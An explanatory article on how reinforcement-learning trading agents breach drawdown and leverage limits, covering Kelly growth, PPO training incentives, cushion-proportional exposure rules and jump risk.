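# Drawdown and Leverage Limits for Reinforcement-Learning Trading Agents

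## What is a trading mandate, and how does a learning agent trade under one?

A trading mandate is an agreement or internal rule that sets what a portfolio may hold and how much risk it may take. Pension funds give mandates to the asset managers they hire, and banks impose them on their own trading desks. The limits apply whether the orders come from a person, a fixed program or a program that has learned to trade from data. Reinforcement learning is one way to build a program that learns. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. In trading, the reward is usually some form of profit, which doesn't include any limit on borrowing or losses.

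### What a mandate contains and who sets it

A mandate for a long-short share account (one that buys some shares and sells borrowed ones) might permit only listed shares and index futures, cap total borrowing, limit the position in any one share to 5% of the account, and require the manager to close all positions once the account has fallen 20% from its highest value. Many mandates also name a benchmark and set a minimum cash balance.

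Several parties write such limits, often for the same account. A client negotiates them in the management agreement. A fund's own rules, and the law behind them, bind anyone who runs the fund. The firm's risk department adds internal limits, usually tighter ones, so that a desk reaches the firm's limit before the client's. The broker that lends cash or shares demands margin, meaning collateral worth a set fraction of the positions' value. An agent has to stay within all of these limits at once, so the tightest one constrains it. The broker's limit differs slightly from the others because the broker can enforce it by selling the positions, without anyone's agreement, if the collateral runs short.

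### Drawdown, leverage and concentration

Write W for the current value of the portfolio after debts, which traders call its equity, and M for the running peak, the highest W so far. Drawdown is the fall from that peak, as a share of the peak:

D = 1 − W/M

The drawdown limit d is the largest drawdown D that the mandate permits. It sets a floor of (1 − d)M, and the cushion is W minus this floor.

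Suppose a portfolio rises from 100 to 120 and then falls to 102. Its drawdown is D = 1 − 102/120 = 15%, even though an investor who joined at the start is still up 2. If the limit is d = 20%, the floor has risen from 80 to 96 and the cushion has shrunk from 20 to 6. The floor rises with each new peak and stays there when the portfolio's value falls, unless the mandate resets the peak at some date.

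The mandate's exact wording can change these numbers considerably. If the same portfolio reached 125 during the day but closed at 120, a later fall to 102 is a drawdown of 18.4% from the intraday peak but 15% from the closing peak. The drafters also have to adjust M for deposits and withdrawals. Otherwise, a client's withdrawal of a fifth of the money would by itself count as a 20% drawdown.

Leverage compares positions with equity. Let xᵢ be the market value of position i, with a minus sign for a short position (a sale of borrowed securities, which gains when the price falls). Then:

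gross leverage = Σ|xᵢ| / W

net leverage = Σxᵢ / W

An account with equity of 100 that is long 150 and short 100 has gross leverage of 2.5 and net leverage of 0.5. The two sides may not offset each other's losses, so a cap on net leverage alone protects little. The account could grow to 1,050 long and 1,000 short and still have net leverage of 0.5. Futures count at the value of the asset they track, which is far larger than the deposit they require. The symbol f stands for exposure as a multiple of equity. For a portfolio with no shorts, f equals both gross and net leverage.

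Take f = 3: positions of 300 on equity of 100, with 200 borrowed. Prices fall by 10%. The positions are now worth 270, the debt is still 200, and equity is 70. Leverage has gone from 3.0 to 270/70 = 3.86, and nobody has traded. Leaving interest aside, a return r on the positions turns f into

f′ = f(1 + r) / (1 + f·r)

and for any f above 1 this rises when prices fall. To get back to 3.0 the account must sell 60 of its remaining 270, in a falling market. Short sellers have the same trouble when prices rise. A short position of 100 on equity of 100 becomes, after a 10% rise, 110 on 90, or gross leverage of 1.22.

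Concentration is how much of a portfolio is held in a few positions. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H = Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the share of position i in gross exposure. Ten equal positions give an H of 0.10, while one position of 55% and nine of 5% give 0.325, about the same as three equal positions. A simpler mandate caps only the largest position.

### Limits on holdings and limits on the path of value

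Leverage and concentration limits restrict what an agent holds. A trader can compute both measures from current positions, prices and equity, and can calculate before sending an order what they will be if the order fills at about the current price. A drawdown limit instead restricts how the account's value changes over time. Drawdown depends on the past through M, and whether a position will take the account through the floor depends on future prices, so an order that passes every holdings check can still lead to a drawdown breach later the same day.

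An action filter, code that sits between the agent and the market, can refuse an order that would push leverage over its cap. The most it can do in advance about drawdown is keep the position small relative to the cushion. In the example above, with a cushion of 6 on equity of 102, a fall of 5.9% takes the portfolio to its floor if f = 1, and a fall of 2% does so if f = 3.

Mandates also differ in how strictly each limit applies. A hard limit admits no exceptions, and crossing it has a fixed consequence, such as closing all positions. A soft limit is a warning level, and a manager who crosses it must explain, obtain consent or cut risk within some period. A firm may well set both, with a soft drawdown limit of 10% and a hard one of 15%.

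Mandates commonly forbid active breaches outright and allow time to cure passive ones. An active breach follows from a trade that the manager or agent made, while a passive breach follows from a move in prices or investor flows without any trade. Under a leverage cap of 3.0, the drift to 3.86 is a passive breach, and buying another 10 of the asset at that point would be an active one. This distinction works poorly for drawdown limits. Falling prices cause nearly every drawdown, so nearly every breach looks passive, but the size of the loss also depends on the leverage f that the manager or agent chose. When prices fall 10%, the account loses 10% at f = 1 and 30% at f = 3.

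### One trading day for a learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment managers, sets out the standard vocabulary of state, action, reward and policy. For example, an agent might trade an index fund every half hour of a six-and-a-half-hour session, acting thirteen times a day. At the open it receives the state, which consists of its position and cash, recent prices and volumes, volatility, and the time left until the close. It then takes an action by choosing f. Half an hour later it receives a reward, the change in W after costs. With f = 1.5 on equity of 100, a rise of 0.4% in the index adds 0.6, and after trading costs of 0.02 the reward is 0.58. The policy is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions.

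Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ]

where S is the state, A the action, R the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. The framework behind this formula is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the future depends on the current state alone. Halperin and colleagues note that designers can often satisfy the assumption by putting enough information into the state. A drawdown limit is a good case of what "enough" means. An agent that sees W = 102 but not M cannot tell whether its cushion is 6 (peak of 120, limit of 20%) or 20.4 (peak of 102), and no amount of training will teach it to behave differently in the two situations.

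Developers mostly train agents on historical or simulated prices, because learning by trial and error is expensive in a live market. One family of methods, policy gradients, adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The agent trades many simulated days with its current policy. For each action, the algorithm then computes the advantage, which is the reward that followed minus the reward expected from that state. If choosing f = 1.5 at ten o'clock turned out better than expected, the algorithm shifts the parameters to make that choice more probable in similar states. The simplest version gives very noisy results. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second function, the critic, to estimate the expected reward.

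Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. It computes the ratio ρ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where Â is the estimated advantage, ε is often 0.2, and "clip" cuts ρ off at the two ends of the range. Suppose the old policy chose f = 1.5 with probability 0.10 and the choice had a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective. Raising it further earns nothing more in that update, so one lucky day cannot rewrite the whole policy. Practitioners call the permitted range of change a trust region, and the name can mislead a risk manager. It limits how fast the probabilities move and puts no bound on f. After some hundreds of small updates the policy can arrive at very high leverage.

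The mandate is part of this loop only if a developer adds it, through the reward, the training method, the available actions or a check on outgoing orders. Halperin and colleagues describe the standard method as risk-neutral because it optimises the mean of total reward and ignores the spread around it.

### Four uses

An agent's job determines how much of its mandate it can break. In order execution, somebody else has already made the investment decision. In an example from Halperin and colleagues, the agent must sell 100,000 shares within an hour. The state includes the shares and minutes left, the action is how many shares to sell now, and the reward is the price received minus penalties for moving the market and for the risk of the unsold shares. This agent can trade badly and at a bad moment, but as long as its actions stay between zero and the remaining quantity, it cannot choose to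 hold three times the client's equity.

In portfolio allocation, drawdown, leverage and concentration limits all apply to the agent's own choices. The action is the set of target weights for the next period, and the usual reward is return net of trading costs, sometimes adjusted for risk. Halperin and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Noguer i Alonso and Srivastava in which a neural network takes in, for example, fifty days of high, low and closing prices and outputs portfolio weights without a separate forecast of returns. Its reward is the average logarithmic return after costs.

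A market maker quotes a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference. The agent sets both quotes and their sizes. Its main risk is inventory, the stock of securities that builds up when customers all trade in the same direction, so the reward normally includes an inventory penalty. The relevant limits are on position size and loss, often over minutes or hours.

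Language-model agents are a newer and looser category. A language model, a network trained to predict text, reads news and prices and produces a trading decision, which other software turns into an order. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed this literature up to the end of September 2026 and found that some of these systems learn by reinforcement, while others rely on further training with examples or on instructions and past results placed in the model's input. When a system relies on instructions and past results, the mandate may be just an English sentence in the input, and no reward has shaped how the model trades under it.

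### How far learned policies trade real money

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets supervisor, regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. But an algorithm in this sense need not have learned anything, and may be a fixed schedule that a programmer wrote by hand.

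The best-documented learned policy in live use executes orders. It runs on Aiden, a platform that RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, offers to clients. According to *About Aiden*, published by the bank's research institute, RBC Borealis, the platform uses deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network as the policy) to buy or sell a given quantity within a given time. The first product's benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, and the second, launched in 2022, uses the price at the moment the order arrives. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, in the trade publication *Risk.net*, described Aiden as live for equities and reported plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest rates. There is little doubt that RBC runs Aiden for clients, but the claim that it improves execution comes from the bank itself.

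There is less evidence on uses beyond execution. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, collected practitioners' views in *AI in Trading* (2026). They reported that AI is mostly used in small modules of larger systems, such as those that forecast price or volume, and that no market-facing system runs with full autonomy. Position, size and price limits are set outside the AI layer. The review's example of two dealers whose reinforcement-learning agents make markets in corporate bonds is an illustrative scenario, not a deployment. FMSB's members are the firms whose controls are in question, so we would expect them to give a reassuring account.

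The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has less reason to reassure and takes much the same view. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) it wrote that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and typically remains subject to approvals that people design, though firms may use self-learning algorithms to generate signals and improve execution. The AFM also surveyed 323 institutions for *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) and found that 53% use AI or intend to within a year. That figure covers any kind of AI, and the main uses are data analysis and information processing, although proprietary traders (firms that trade their own money) also use it to forecast prices and optimise strategies. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue more generally in *An agentic bank?* that claims of AI adoption at banks deserve some suspicion while nobody has a clear definition of adoption.

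Traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, *Risk.net*, 20 November 2026). They have an interest in saying so, but their first reason is relevant to mandates, because an employer has to weigh the risk that an agent exceeds its authority against the salary saved by replacing a trader.

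Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues included, 80 describe systems that produce tradable actions and evaluate them in a backtest (a replay of past prices), a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of those 80 report explicit transaction costs. Halperin and colleagues similarly complain that many reinforcement-learning traders are proofs of concept in environments without realistic delays, frictions or data errors. CFA Institute's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short brief on the chapter by Halperin and colleagues, recommends moving from prototype to real money in stages, starting with training on past data, then a realistic simulator, then "shadow mode", in which the policy runs alongside the existing process. Only after that should the policy connect to the trading systems, with hard limits, human approvals and a kill switch, which cancels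 open orders and stops further trading.

Private users and crypto platforms need not go through these stages. Observer's *The Personality Problem at the Heart of A.I. Trading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes major exchanges and trading platforms rolling out agents that carry out multi-step strategies without continuous human prompts. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that trades prediction markets around the clock, with a language model estimating the probabilities. He cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on the prediction market Polymarket. The figure is second-hand and does not distinguish agents that have learned a policy from rewards from those that follow a script or a prompt. Still, a survey of asset managers or a discussion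 among wholesale dealers would not cover traders like the hydrologist.

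## Why does an agent trained for expected profit exceed its limits?

If profit is the only reward, training pushes an agent towards the largest position it can take. Let μ be the expected return of an index above the interest rate on borrowed money, say 6% a year. An account with exposure of f times its equity has an expected return of fμ above that interest rate, which is 6% of equity at f = 1, 30% at f = 5 and 120% at f = 20. Each extra unit of exposure adds the same 6 points, so expected return keeps rising with f. If μ is negative, the largest short position has the highest expected return.

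A policy-gradient algorithm follows this slope and raises f, because simulated days with a higher f earn more on average when μ is positive. PPO's clipping only slows the increase. It ends at the developer's bound on actions, at the broker's margin requirement, or at the size where the agent's own orders move the price enough to use up the expected gain.

A developer can set the bound at the mandate's leverage cap, which keeps the agent within the cap whenever it sends an order. But the agent's leverage will be at the cap nearly all the time. With a cap of 3.0, the 10% fall in prices from the earlier example pushes the account's leverage above the cap and its drawdown past a 20% limit.

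A leverage cap can also affect what the agent learns. *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning trader that stayed long in Apple shares throughout a fall in their price. According to the paper, the leverage cap had forced the agent to buy back part of its short positions after prices rose. This lowered the expected return on short selling, so the agent learned to avoid it.

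### Expected profit and long-run growth

Gamblers faced this problem long before machine learning. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, considers a player who can bet any amount at even odds on a coin toss he is more likely to win than lose. To maximise expected wealth, he has to stake everything on every toss. If he has a 53% chance of winning each toss, ten such bets turn 100 into 179 on average. That average comes from a 0.17% chance of ending with 102,400 and a 99.83% chance of ending with nothing.

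The average over all possible outcomes is a poor guide to one account because gains and losses multiply. An account that loses 50% and then gains 50% is down 25%. The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the factors by which the account multiplies, and for small, frequent price moves this comes to

g(f) = fμ − f²σ²/2

where σ is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly return, and g is growth above the interest rate. The gain from exposure rises in proportion to f, while the cost of fluctuations rises with its square. Growth therefore peaks at f* = μ/σ², the Kelly fraction, after John Kelly, who proposed the rule in 1956. With μ = 6% and σ = 20%, f* is 1.5. The last two columns below leave interest aside and assume that the trader continuously restores f to its target.

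| Exposure f | Expected excess return | Long-run growth | 100 after ten years, average | 100 after ten years, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 182 | 149 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 4.5% | 246 | 157 |
| 3 | 18% | 0% | 605 | 100 |
| 5 | 30% | −20% | 2,009 | 14 |

An agent that maximises expected profit prefers the bottom row, and more expensive borrowing would hardly change its choice. Thorp gives the example of an index with an 11% return, 15% volatility and 6% interest, for which f* is 2.22. If borrowing costs 2 percentage points more, f* drops to 1.33, but the excess return is still positive, and only its sign matters to a profit maximiser.

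Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a standard algorithm has this problem. ("Non-ergodic" means that the average over many runs differs from the average along one long run.) Their agent starts with 100 and chooses in each round what share of its wealth to stake on a fair coin. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Expected wealth is highest when the agent stakes everything each round, but the typical account then shrinks by about 5% a round. Staking 25% gives the highest long-run growth.

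Baumann and colleagues trained PPO to bet on a coin toss for 100,000 episodes with profit as the reward, then ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median account ended at 0.00025. When they changed the reward to the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645. The profit-trained policy also had a lower mean, 115 against 15,883, even though it was trained to maximize expected wealth. They traced this to rare, enormous wins. Over a million runs, the same policy's mean was about 48,010, but 100 runs will rarely include one of those wins. Training did include some, which led the algorithm to assign high values to risky stakes. A coin toss is far simpler than a market, so noisy or misleading data cannot explain the result.

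### Growth maximisation under a drawdown limit

Rewarding growth instead of profit cures the worst of the overbetting, but the Kelly fraction is still too large for most mandates. Thorp gives the probability that an account with exposure f = c·f* ever falls to a share x of its starting value:

P = x^(2/c − 1), for c between 0 and 2

At full Kelly, c = 1 and the exponent is 1, so the chance of wealth ever falling to half its starting value is 50%. At half Kelly, the exponent is 3 and the chance is 12.5%, but growth is a quarter lower. The formula assumes that prices move without jumps, that the trader readjusts continuously and at no cost, that μ and σ are constant and known, and that wealth is measured relative to cash. These probabilities apply over an unlimited horizon, so the chance within any one year is smaller.

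These assumptions mostly make the result look better than it would be in practice. In October 1987 the S&P 500 index fell 23% in a day, and Thorp calculates that an account's leverage would have risen from 2.0 to 2.85 before it could sell anything. At f = 5, the account would have lost all its equity and owed money. He also expects forecasts of excess return to be too high more often than too low. If the true μ in the example is 3% instead of 6%, an agent at f = 1.5 is holding twice the Kelly fraction, so its growth is zero and its account is certain to halve at some point.

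A mandate measures losses from the running peak, which is stricter than measuring them from the start. *Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments* uses a continuous model in which the long-run share of time that an account spends more than a fraction D below its peak is (1 − D)^(2/c − 1), where c is the fraction of the Kelly bet that the investor takes. A full-Kelly investor is therefore more than 20% below the peak 80% of the time, and a half-Kelly investor 51% of the time.

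One can also calculate the chance that the account multiplies by y before its first drawdown of d. With a = 2/c − 1, it is

y^(−k), where k = a / ((1 − d)^(−a) − 1)

For a full-Kelly investor with a 20% limit, k is 4, and the chance of doubling without a breach is 1 in 16. At half Kelly it is about 1 in 9. The probability goes to zero as y grows, because each new peak is followed by another chance of a breach. In this model, an agent that holds any constant exposure, however small, eventually breaches any drawdown limit. To stay within a limit, the agent has to cut its exposure as its wealth falls toward that limit.

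*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) therefore adds a loss limit to the growth objective by capping the probability that wealth ever falls below a given share of its starting value. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of losing more than 30% must stay under 10%. By Thorp's formula, an investor with that limit has to hold about 27% of the Kelly fraction, or f = 0.4 in the example above.

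Bets that look nearly safe can cause the largest losses. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the example of a coin bet that wins 99% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 98% of wealth. Over 252 bets, the chance of at least one loss is 92%, and a single loss causes a 98% drawdown. Ziemba (2016) lists extremely large bets on favourable short-term opportunities among the bad properties of the Kelly rule.

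### Peaks, horizons and histories

Without the running peak M, as the earlier example showed, an agent cannot know its cushion. De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, show how much this matters. In their model a price can fall by any amount between two trades, so the investor may put no more than the cushion at risk. The largest permitted exposure is

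1 − (1 − d)M/W

For the account in that example, with W = 102 and a 20% limit, the loss that would reach the limit is 5.9% of equity if the peak was 120 and 20% if the peak is 102. Giving the agent the missing information adds little to its state. De Franco and colleagues prove that the ratio of equity to its peak, W/M, can replace the two separate values in the state for an investor with constant relative risk aversion, whose preferred exposure doesn't depend on wealth.

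However, leaving the peak, M, out of the agent's observations causes breaches only once a developer has added a drawdown penalty or a forced exit. The agent then can't tell from its observations when the penalty will apply, so it can only trade less everywhere or ignore the penalty. An agent that learns from profit alone wouldn't act differently if it observed M, since its reward doesn't depend on M.

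The discount factor γ can give late losses too little weight in training. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an algorithmic trader that optimises realised profit as an example of the standard discounted objective. With γ = 0.99 and thirteen half-hourly actions a day, a reward twenty trading days (260 steps) away counts for 7% of its size. Suppose a position earns 0.02 at each step over those twenty days and then loses 10. The client loses 4.8 in total, but the discounted value is 1.85 − 0.73 = 1.12, so training favours the position. Selling insurance against market falls has roughly this pattern of small, steady gains followed by a large loss. With γ = 0.999, the discounted value is −3.1 and the agent would learn to avoid the trade.

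Short episodes can also hide a large drawdown. An episode is one run of the simulator from start to reset. If each episode lasts a day and the peak resets at the open, an account that loses 1% a day is down 20.6% after 23 days, yet no episode contains a loss of more than 1%.

The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on episode length. Agents chose between a safe multiplier of wealth and a risky one, while the probability of the bad outcome varied. Agents trained on single choices switched to the safe option only where expected value favoured it. Those that faced the choice repeatedly within an episode switched at a lower probability, near the point where long-run growth favoured safety. The tutorial attributes this to enormous wins becoming so rare on long runs that the agent hardly ever meets one. Longer episodes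 are therefore more a practical help than a cure, since the 100,000 training episodes of the 2023 experiment did contain such wins.

Dropping discounting and maximising the average reward per step does not help either. Baumann and colleagues point out that this objective still takes an expectation, so the best strategy in the coin game is still to stake everything. They leave open how discounting relates to the gap between expected and typical outcomes.

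Training data often contain few of the events that cause breaches. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trained a PPO agent on about 45,300 daily observations, covering 30 shares over some 1,500 days from 2013 to 2018. Shares tend to fall together in a crisis, so the effective sample is much smaller. The period also excludes the 2008 crisis and the crash of March 2020. The agent's reward includes a drawdown penalty, but the agent can learn from it only through drawdowns in its training data.

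Thorp's chapter gives an example of a quiet history leading to excessive leverage, with no learning agent involved. Art Quaife, an analyst, calculated growth-optimal portfolios for a company from 63 months of data ending in June 1997, during what Thorp calls the greatest bull market in history. With unlimited borrowing, the optimal portfolio held 12.6 times equity in an S&P 500 fund, 6.3 times in Berkshire Hathaway and 1.2 times in a biotechnology company. At this leverage of 20, a 5% fall in all three wipes out the account. Thorp says it would be foolish to hold this portfolio, and margin rules limited the company to leverage of 2 anyway. Quaife was maximising logarithmic growth, which is a risk-averse objective, but it did not protect against an unrepresentative sample.

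### A stop-loss that works only in the simulator

A developer may try to enforce the floor with a stop-loss, an instruction to close the position when the account falls to a set value. If the simulator models the exit poorly, training with the stop-loss can lead the agent to gamble.

If a simulator assumes that losing bets end exactly at the account's floor, the agent learns to bet most heavily just above that floor. Suppose the account is 2 points above the floor and the agent can take a bet that wins or loses 6 points at even odds. The bet's true average profit is zero. In the simulator, however, the agent gains 6 points half the time and loses only 2 the other half, so the bet appears to earn 2 points on average. For a bet of b points and a smaller cushion of k points above the floor, the apparent gain is (b − k)/2, which grows as the bet gets larger or the cushion shrinks.

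In a market that jumps past the floor (gap risk), a losing bet costs the full 6 points. The average profit is zero, and half the time the account ends 4 points below its floor.

The 2 points wouldn't exist in a market without jumps either. If the price moves in small, fair steps and the stop fills exactly at the floor, some paths that would have gone on to win hit the floor first and are closed at a loss. The chance of reaching +6 before −2 is then 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the average is 6/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0. The simulator caps the loss at 2 but leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, which is an easy mistake to make when prices are checked only at the end of each interval. Developers create the same incentive if they end the episode at the floor and leave any further loss out of the reward.

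### What risk-averse rewards change

Few careful developers would train on raw profit today, and a risk-averse reward, such as the logarithmic one in the coin experiment, removes the incentive to take unlimited leverage. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) trains a PPO agent on a composite reward that balances return against risk. *PPO-HRAP* (2026), a PPO method for risk-controlled trading, starts from the logarithmic return and subtracts penalties for a growing drawdown, departure from a target exposure, and turnover.

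Economists describe risk aversion with a coefficient A, where A = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility and higher values to more caution. In the continuous model the best exposure is

f = μ/(Aσ²)

With A = 3 and the earlier numbers, f is 0.5, well below any ordinary leverage cap. A reward based on the Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation, does less to limit leverage. Doubling f doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so before costs the ratio is the same at every level of leverage, and the agent has no reason to choose a low one.

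Even with A = 3, the agent stays within its leverage limit only in some market conditions. If volatility falls from 20% to 8% and μ stays at 6%, the best exposure rises from 0.5 to 3.1. The agent then exceeds a cap of 3.0, although its reward and risk aversion have not changed.

The agent can also still breach its drawdown limit, because this exposure doesn't depend on the cushion. It holds f = 0.5 both at a new peak and when it is 2 points above the floor. By the formula above, it has an 82% chance of breaching a 20% drawdown limit before it doubles its money, though doubling would typically take about 28 years.

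*PPO-HRAP* comes closer to a mandate because it measures drawdown from the running peak and raises the penalty when expected market volatility is high. But in a given market state, each additional point of drawdown adds the same penalty, so going from 20% to 21% is penalized as much as going from 10% to 11%, even if the mandate's limit is 20%. Whenever the expected profit from exceeding the limit outweighs the added penalty, the highest-reward policy breaches the limit.

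## Can a drawdown limit be guaranteed?

An agent can guarantee a drawdown limit if it reduces its exposure as its drawdown nears the limit, and if prices never fall further between two trades than it has allowed for. A developer can program the reduction but has to assume how far prices could fall, so the guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

### Exposure in proportion to the cushion

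Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out the best policy for an investor with a drawdown limit. For investors with constant relative risk aversion, the best risky exposure is proportional to the cushion. If the investor maximises long-run logarithmic growth, the multiple is the Kelly fraction, as *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) sets out:

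exposure = (μ/σ²)(W − (1 − d)M)

With μ = 6% and σ = 20%, the multiple is 1.5. If d is 20% and wealth is at a peak of 100, the floor is 80, the cushion is 20 and the exposure is 30, whereas an unconstrained Kelly investor would hold 150. If wealth then falls to 90, the cushion shrinks to 10 and the exposure to 15.

If prices move continuously and the agent trades at every moment, the account never reaches its floor. Each 1% fall in the price takes 1.5% off the cushion. The agent then sells a little, so the next 1% fall takes 1.5% off a smaller cushion. While the account stays below its peak, and leaving interest aside, the cushion C after time t is

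C(t) = C(0) · (S(t)/S(0))^1.5 · exp(−0.375σ²t)

where S is the price. All three factors are positive as long as the price is, so C is positive too. A rapid fall of 37% in the price halves the cushion, and a further 37% halves it again.

Constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI), an older method that asset managers still use, also holds a multiple of the cushion, but above a floor that doesn't depend on how the account performs. A floor tied to the running peak makes the agent more cautious after gains than CPPI's floor would. From the peak of 100, a gain of 10 raises the floor to 88 and the cushion to 22, so exposure goes from 30 to 33. Exposure would have risen to 45 if the floor had stayed at 80. A loss of 10 from the same peak cuts exposure to 15. Grossman and Zhou show that the investor's exposure can be expected to fall at a new peak and rise near the floor. They conjecture that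 if many investors followed this policy, their reluctance to add risk would create "resistance" as the market approached an all-time high.

Cvitanić and Karatzas extended the result to several assets in *On Portfolio Optimization under "Drawdown" Constraints* (1995), and linked it to the simpler problem without a drawdown limit. Cherny and Obłój extended this work to much more general price models in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model* (2011). They obtain the best account under the limit by applying an explicit transformation to the best account without it.

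In the logarithmic case, the transformation shows how much the guarantee reduces growth. If both accounts start at 1, the constrained account's peak equals the Kelly account's peak raised to the power d. When the Kelly account doubles to a new peak, the constrained account's peak is therefore up by only 15% (2^0.2 = 1.15). Long-run growth above interest falls from 4.5% a year to 0.9%. An account with a constant f = 0.3, the constrained account's exposure at its peak, would grow by 1.6% a year but would eventually breach the limit.

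### Trading in steps

Real agents trade at intervals, and the price can move a long way before the next trade. Write g for the largest fall in price that can occur between two trades (not the growth rate g(f) used earlier). The worst loss in one step is f·g·W. For the floor to hold, this loss must not exceed the cushion, which gives

f ≤ (1 − (1 − d)M/W) / g

In *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) proved that an investor in one stock is guaranteed to keep drawdown within d if and only if the exposure stays within this bound at every step. Short positions have a matching bound that uses the largest possible rise. The proof requires returns to be limited in size, but not independent. The rule by De Franco and colleagues, which allows for a fall of any size, is the case g = 100%.

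With d = 20%, the largest permitted exposure is:

| Current drawdown | Largest f if g = 10% | Largest f if g = 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| 15% | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 19% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column allows for a one-day market fall like the one in October 1987. An agent that must stay within its drawdown limit on such a day can never borrow under this mandate.

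The bound is 1/g times the cushion, or 10 times the cushion when g is 10%. The Kelly multiple in the example is 1.5, so an agent that follows the Grossman-Zhou formula would stay above its floor through any single fall of less than 67%. Its policy might still not be the best one. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (Klass and Nowicki, 2005) shows that the strategy can stop being growth-optimal when trading happens in steps.

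Hsieh and Barmish tested their rule on Tesla shares in 2014, with a drawdown limit of 5% and no borrowing. They estimated the distribution of returns from 60 days of prices, whose worst daily fall was 4.9%. The rule therefore permitted a multiple of up to 20.2, and they found that 11.15 gave the highest expected logarithmic growth. Over the next 60 trades, an account of 10,000 ended at about 10,050 with a drawdown of 5%. The Kelly strategy without a drawdown limit ended at 11,360 but fell 22.5% from its peak. The test ignored trading costs, and at a multiple of 11.15 a one-day fall of 9% would have breached the drawdown limit.

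### When prices fall further than the bound

Suppose the agent sets g at 10% and takes the largest position the bound allows, and the price then falls by 23%. The account loses 2.3 times its cushion. From a peak of 100 with f = 2.0, it loses 46 and ends at 54, below the floor of 80. If the account had already fallen to 85, the exposure would be 50, and the same fall would take it to 73.5. The breach is smaller because the agent had already cut its position. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) points out that with enough borrowing the account can also end up owing money. At f = 2.0, this happens if the price falls by more than 50%.

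The right value of g depends on how long the agent may have to wait before it can trade. An agent that acts every half hour still has to wait overnight, over weekends and through trading halts. If it allows for a 5% fall in half an hour but 10% overnight, then when its equity is at its peak it may hold f = 4 during the day, if the leverage cap allows, but must cut f to 2 before the close.

Infrequent trading can break the floor even when prices never jump. *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading* (Balder, Brandl and Mahayni, 2005) models continuous prices and an investor who can trade only on fixed dates. If p is the chance of breaking the floor in one interval, the chance over n intervals is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an investor who holds 12 times the cushion and trades monthly, a fall of about 8% within a month breaks the floor. The chance of a breach within a year is about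 1% at 10% volatility and 54% at 20% volatility. Trading 48 times a year reduces the 54% to 6%, and trading 96 times reduces it to 0.1%. An agent that trades many times a day is therefore unlikely to break the floor through ordinary fluctuations, and most of its remaining risk comes from jumps.

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, point out that if prices are continuous and an investor can trade at every moment, a higher multiple raises the expected return without limit and never breaks the floor. They call this paradoxical, but a profit-maximising agent trained in a simulator with these assumptions would choose the largest multiple available.

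Their own model adds jumps. The floor then breaks at the first jump larger than 1/m, where m is the multiple, and the chance of this happening within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

where λ is the yearly frequency of jumps of at least that size. They fitted the model to ten years of daily prices for Microsoft and General Motors, ending in December 2006. A 5% chance of a breach over five years corresponded to a multiple of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors. At 5.5 the account survives a sudden fall of up to 18%, and the 5% figure amounts to one larger fall in roughly a century. Ten years of prices can say little about so rare an event, so the estimate rests mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

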